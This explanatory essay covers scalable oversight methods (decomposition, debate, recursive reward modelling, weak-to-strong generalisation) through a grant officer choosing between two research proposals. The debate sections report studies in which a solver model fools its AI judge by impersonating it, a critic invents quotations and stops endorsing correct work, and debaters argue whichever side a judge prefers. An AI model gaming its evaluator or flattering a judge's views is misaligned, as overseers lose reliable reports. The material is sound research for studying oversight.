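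Keeping a model close to the original does not guarantee that it will avoid bad habits either. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the model was still very close to its starting point by the usual measure. A penalty for large changes will hardly discourage a bad habit that requires only a small one.

The officer can't limit optimisation that happens outside the foundation. A's team might have used an AI tool to write 100 drafts and submitted the one that a public model rated highest. If her own system resembles that model, it will then tend to overrate A for the same reasons. If B's team wrote only one draft, B's lower score could be more reliable. She can ask both teams how they chose their final versions, or compare the proposals using plain-language summaries written by someone else.

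## Applying scalable oversight to taste judgments

If A's team polished its proposal against a public model, the programme officer can't rely on a similar model's score. She also may not know the field well enough to judge the two proposals herself. Researchers have suggested several methods, called scalable oversight, for using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The officer would still make the decision, but she would answer an easier question than which proposal is more promising.

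These methods are still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes most of the discussion so far as theoretical. Nearly all the experiments use tasks with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the methods had worked.

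### Splitting the question

Decomposition replaces one hard question with several easier ones. For A and B, an AI system might assess whether each study has enough patients, whether anyone has already done the work, whether the team can finish in three years, and how much the result would matter. The officer sees each answer with the evidence for it. She can send the first question to a statistician and search for earlier work herself.

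This assumes that someone can judge each part correctly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods rely on one person to give a clear, correct answer to every sub-question, even though experts will still disagree about some of them. In the officer's list, "How much would the result matter?" is hardly easier to answer than her original question.

A careful check could settle only about a third of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues recorded for TASTE, those that came from misreadings, unclear text or missed earlier work. When two reviewers have different expectations or priorities, splitting the question would show the officer where they differ, but checking the proposals again wouldn't show her who is right. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say how often that is true is an open question.

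Some specialists can help without being able to answer the question. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such answers to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For each question they pick one option at random and ask the specialist in that area whether it is correct. Suppose there are K options, and the model avoids the option that the specialist ruled out in a share q of cases. Then:

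Estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90 per cent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. This estimate needs almost four times as many answers as one based on answers that identify the correct option. It also requires every question to have exactly one correct option, and a funding round may have none. If a statistician rules out B's method, the officer has a good reason to reject B, but that doesn't show that A deserves the money.

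Correct answers to all the sub-questions may not be enough to answer the main one. Suppose A will succeed only if four steps all work, and the officer's advisers correctly give each step an 80 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, A's chance of success is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If all four depend on whether one new imaging technique works, they will succeed or fail together, and A's chance is 80 per cent. If B would be equally valuable and has a 60 per cent chance, the officer should fund B in the first case and A in the second, although her advisers' four answers are the same in both.

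Bowkis and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. Most scalable oversight methods combine sub-answers by simple logic and have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Some dependencies are obvious, as when two studies use the same technique, but others are harder to find, because three pieces of evidence can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. Bayesian networks, which engineers use to assess the safety of complex systems, might help because they record which uncertainties depend on which. But someone has to decide which uncertainties to connect, and for a new line of research that takes much the same judgment as choosing between A and B.

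### Training AI helpers

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains AI systems to help people with evaluation. A developer starts with something people can check unaided, such as whether a study has a control group, and trains a helper on their verdicts. People then use that helper to evaluate something harder, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and those verdicts train another helper. After several rounds, the officer would read proposals A and B alongside helpers' reports on statistics, feasibility and earlier work. Her choice could then help train the system that recommends proposals.

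The method assumes that a person with helpers can judge each task well enough to train the next helper. Some evidence supports this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies in which criticism written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented flaws. Larger models produced work that was harder to criticise, but they were also better critics.

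For a taste judgment, some helper has to learn which results matter, and it is hard to think of a simpler, checkable task that would teach this. The developer could train the helper on citations or reviewers' opinions, but it would then learn to predict those. Suppose the reviewers who trained the novelty helper tended to mistake unfamiliar jargon for new ideas. The officer would see a report praising A's novelty and prefer A partly for that reason, and the next system would learn from her verdict to value jargon too. If a helper that checks code made a similar mistake, the developer might notice when the program crashed.

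### Two models argue before a judge

In a debate, one model argues for A and another for B, and the officer reads the exchange and decides. She doesn't have to check everything, because each model has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. A long argument might come down to whether nine patients are enough for B's preliminary study, a question she could take to a statistician. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate with colleagues in 2018, also co-authored Bowkis's criticism of it.

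*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about a scientific or technological subject outside their expertise, such as the history of supersonic airliners. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. For comparison, some people questioned a single model that argued for one statement, which could be the false one.

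| What people saw and how the researchers counted answers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly improved on people's first answers, but those were worse than chance. The debate group's final score was 57.6 per cent, and about 90 people, the size of that group, would score at least that well by guessing about one time in eleven. The nine-point gap between the debate group and the people who heard only one side could also easily be luck. The group votes and a result on confidence are more encouraging. In the experiments where people read a debate and then answered the question debated, 61 per cent of all answers were right, but people who were at least 85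 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time.

AI judges gained less from reading debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, though that drop may be due to chance. The researchers also had panels of three copies of Sonnet 4 discuss the debates. When one judge disagreed with both others, it gave up a right answer 26 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18 per cent. Newer models may do better, but this is a reason not to treat a unanimous panel of identical models as several opinions.

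Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. A strong model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of it criticised or endorsed the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Debate beat one-sided argument in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no detectable difference in the other two.

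In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the judges tended to summarise the criticism instead. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it suggests that the officer should look up whether an objection to A is correct. She may not need a whole debate, because nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

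These experiments tested debate as a way of judging finished answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model, which puts much more optimisation pressure on the judge. Their model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to solve difficult mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker, fixed model judged each solution by voting eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

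When trained without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic in about 90 per cent of its solutions. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and held up much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45 per cent. For taste, the slower decline matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

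The critic also learned to exploit the judge. It won almost every exchange by writing long criticisms until Kenton and colleagues limited their length. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because objecting brought more reward. If it had been criticising research proposals, a developer might not have recognised the problem, since a critic that defeats 95 per cent of proposals could be cheating or could be right that the field is weak. Kenton and colleagues call whether these benefits transfer to subjects without checkable answers the most critical open question.

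In an earlier experiment, Carro, Mester and colleagues (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, 2025) recorded four models' opinions on 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They then told each model about a judge who probably held the opposite view and let it choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. An officer who tells two debaters that her foundation favors bold ideas may therefore hear a stronger case for boldness than the proposals deserve. She could instead assign the sides and not reveal her preferences.

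The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. This gives debate some support, because a model that believes the truth should have an advantage in defending it. But if both models learned from the same papers that A's method is the future, the one defending A will probably argue better whether or not the method is any good. A different model compared the arguments in pairs and rated those that went against the debater's belief as higher in quality. Since the questions had no right answers, nobody could calculate whether debate had made the judge more accurate.

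A debate about A and B should work best where one side has a fact wrong. Suppose instead that A could open a new field in fifteen years, while B would probably help some patients in three. Both debaters can be honest about that. The officer may understand the choice better after reading them, but neither debater has a lie to expose, and she may just pick the one whose priorities are closer to hers.

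### Trusting a skill to carry over

A developer can also train the system on tasks that people can check, which Bowkis and colleagues call training proxies, and rely on the skill carrying over to A and B. The officer then sees only a recommendation and the system's good scores on other tasks. Predicting the results of finished experiments might be a proxy for choosing proposals, since both require some understanding of why experiments fail. But a system could become excellent at predicting results without learning which results matter.

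The developer would also have trouble telling whether the skill had carried over. Someone would have to score the system's choices between proposals, and if people could do that reliably, the developer wouldn't need a proxy. Some people expect training on a broad enough range of checkable tasks to produce good judgment elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues don't count models' good writing as evidence for this, since models probably learned to write well from people's feedback on writing.

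Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on a different kind of transfer. A weak supervisor labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model trained on those labels may still end up better than its supervisor. It might already know the subject and need the labels only to work out what the supervisor wants. Researchers usually report how much of the possible improvement the weak labels achieved:

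Share of gap closed = (score with weak labels − starting score) / (score with correct labels − starting score)

If a model starts at 60 per cent, reaches 75 with weak labels and would have reached 80 with correct ones, the weak labels close 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the gap.

*Trust Functions* (2026) tests a method that learns which of a weak teacher's labels to trust. The tests cover world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, and compare the method with simpler rules, such as keeping only the labels the teacher is sure of or those two weak teachers agree on. "Near-lossless" in the paper's title means that the student does nearly as well as it would with correct labels. The researchers needed correct labels to measure this, as did Anthropic in its project with AI agents on the same problem.

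A strong student, like an attribution model, can ignore its teacher's scattered mistakes but will tend to learn the consistent ones, such as a programme officer's habit of undervaluing slow, unglamorous work. If the student starts to disagree with her, she can't easily tell whether it has better taste or has misunderstood what she wants. She also can't use the formula, because there are no correct labels for A and B.

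### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly worried about deciding whether the next AI system is safe, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. That decision is far more dangerous than awarding a research grant, and they imagine AI agents doing most of the research behind it. Ten papers might each suggest that the system is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, a company that treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident, even if it finds no mistake in any experiment.

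They also expect people to find fewer of the mistakes in AI research than in human research. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. AI agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents that share training data and weights will tend to repeat one another's errors, and reviewers may hurry because the agents produce so much work. Eventually, some of the agents' arguments might use concepts that people can't understand.

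The argument about training seems the strongest of these, because Wen and colleagues measured that effect on tasks with known answers. The argument about strange mistakes is less certain, because a strange mistake can be easy to notice. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors current models make are relatively easy to catch, but they worry that this will change as people give AI agents work that is harder to verify.

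Most sciences can recover from such errors, but a company that wrongly decides a dangerous system is safe may not get a second chance. The grant officer is in a much better position, because a bad grant wastes money and she will make other grants. But she may never notice if the system keeps rejecting good but unfashionable work.

### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith is more hopeful. In an April 2025 essay on automating AI safety research, he argues that the difficulty depends on how people check each kind of work. Some research only has to improve a number. Most natural science is less clear-cut, but experiments and mathematics help people settle disagreements, and he thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating it. Their record is much weaker in what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the distant future, where they can do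 little but think and argue.

He believes much of AI safety research resembles ordinary experimental science, so AI systems could do a great deal of it under human supervision, including thousands of experiments on debate, decomposition and the inner workings of models. The results would help people evaluate the conceptual work. He also expects companies to invest in better evaluation for commercial reasons, since they want AI to design products and look for cancer treatments. A foundation could benefit from that investment without paying for it.

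He also doesn't think supervisors need to evaluate superhuman work right away. A huge team of crowdworkers probably couldn't assess new work in string theory, however many debates they read. Physicists assessing work at the level of the best physicists have a much easier task. The officer can hire a physicist, though her own expertise may be closer to the crowdworkers'.

When supervisors can't judge an output well, Carlsmith suggests relying more on evidence about the process that produced it. Supervisors can study how the system behaves when they know the answer, and researchers can look inside it for signs of how it makes decisions. People already do this with one another. When her colleague recommends A, the officer has good reason to believe that he read both proposals and is trying to help, which makes his unexplained opinion worth more. As Carlsmith points out, she doesn't automatically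 have such evidence about an AI system, so the same recommendation from the system needs closer checking.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument exposes a weakness in this, because evidence about the process comes mostly from cases that people can check, and the officer wants to know about one that she can't. Carlsmith accepts that this is a problem of generalisation, and he says it is an open question how far even imitating a trusted expert would extend to unfamiliar work. No theory yet predicts when skills carry over, and Bowkis and colleagues cite Carlsmith on the need for one.

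Carlsmith counts research taste as a normal part of experimental science, because a choice of direction usually implies testable predictions. If the system prefers A because it expects B's method to fail in small samples, the foundation could pay for a short pilot study before deciding. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies less where such tests are possible, because their worst case depends on having no safe way to learn from mistakes, and a foundation usually has several.

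Still, the success of science is weaker evidence for human taste than Carlsmith suggests. Science can progress even if people are poor at picking projects, as long as many groups try different things and the failures become visible. The reviewers who preferred AI-written ideas until someone carried them out were judging ordinary experimental research. The experiments corrected their mistake, but the correction would have come too late for a foundation that had already spent the money.

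Carlsmith also concedes that combining varied evidence into an overall risk assessment is partly conceptual work. He differs from Bowkis and colleagues mainly over how much new conceptual work this will take and whether people will need a lot of AI help with it. A funder that makes many small grants and follows up on them has good reason to share his optimism. Bowkis and colleagues' warning seems more apt for a foundation about to commit its whole endowment to one research programme, especially if all the favourable reports came from copies of the same model.

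### How to test these methods

Bowkis and colleagues propose two ways to study scalable oversight on taste judgments while having a standard to score them against. One uses tasks that specialists can judge easily and outsiders can't. Researchers could give pairs of chemistry proposals to programme officers with no background in chemistry, let half the officers read a debate about each pair, and see which group agrees more often with experienced chemists. If the officers agreed with the chemists 55 per cent of the time without the debates and 65 per cent with them, the researchers would need about 370 judgments from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

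This would show whether debate can give an outsider a specialist's judgment, which is most of what many supervisors want. It can't show whether debate corrects errors that the specialists share. If chemists overrate a fashionable technique, a debate that persuaded the officers to ignore the technique would count as a failure. The researchers would also have to choose pairs on which the chemists reliably agree, and those are likely to be easier to judge than A and B.

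The second proposal uses finished research that the AI system hasn't seen. Researchers could give the system the notes from the first half of a project, ask what to do next, and compare its answer with what the scientists later found. They could also have non-specialists work through the project with AI help, using different review methods, and see which method most often leads to the right result. Because the score depends on the project's actual findings, the test can catch a mistake that every expert would have made at the time.

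Researchers first have to be sure that the system hasn't seen the research it is tested on. A reader of *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research*, a 2026 post, challenged its claim that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised a paper, because the model came out in October 2025 and the paper in December. Overlooking memorisation would be worse, since a memorised result can look like excellent judgment. Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem with a public leaderboard that will score proposals written today against research that doesn't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models, which leaves more finished research to test them on, but a review method that catches a weak model's mistakes may not catch a stronger model's. Finished research also usually can't show what the rejected options would have produced.

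Bowkis and colleagues also suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The officer can run a small version herself by taking an old proposal, cutting the number of patients to a level that a statistician agrees is too low, and seeing whether the debaters or helpers point this out. She should also include some unaltered proposals to find out how often the critics object to things that are fine. To test for taste, she would need, for example, two equally careful old proposals, one of which experienced reviewers independently found much more interesting. If the debate leads her to the flawed sample size every time but to the more interesting proposal only half the time, she can use it to check statistics and get advice on importance elsewhere.
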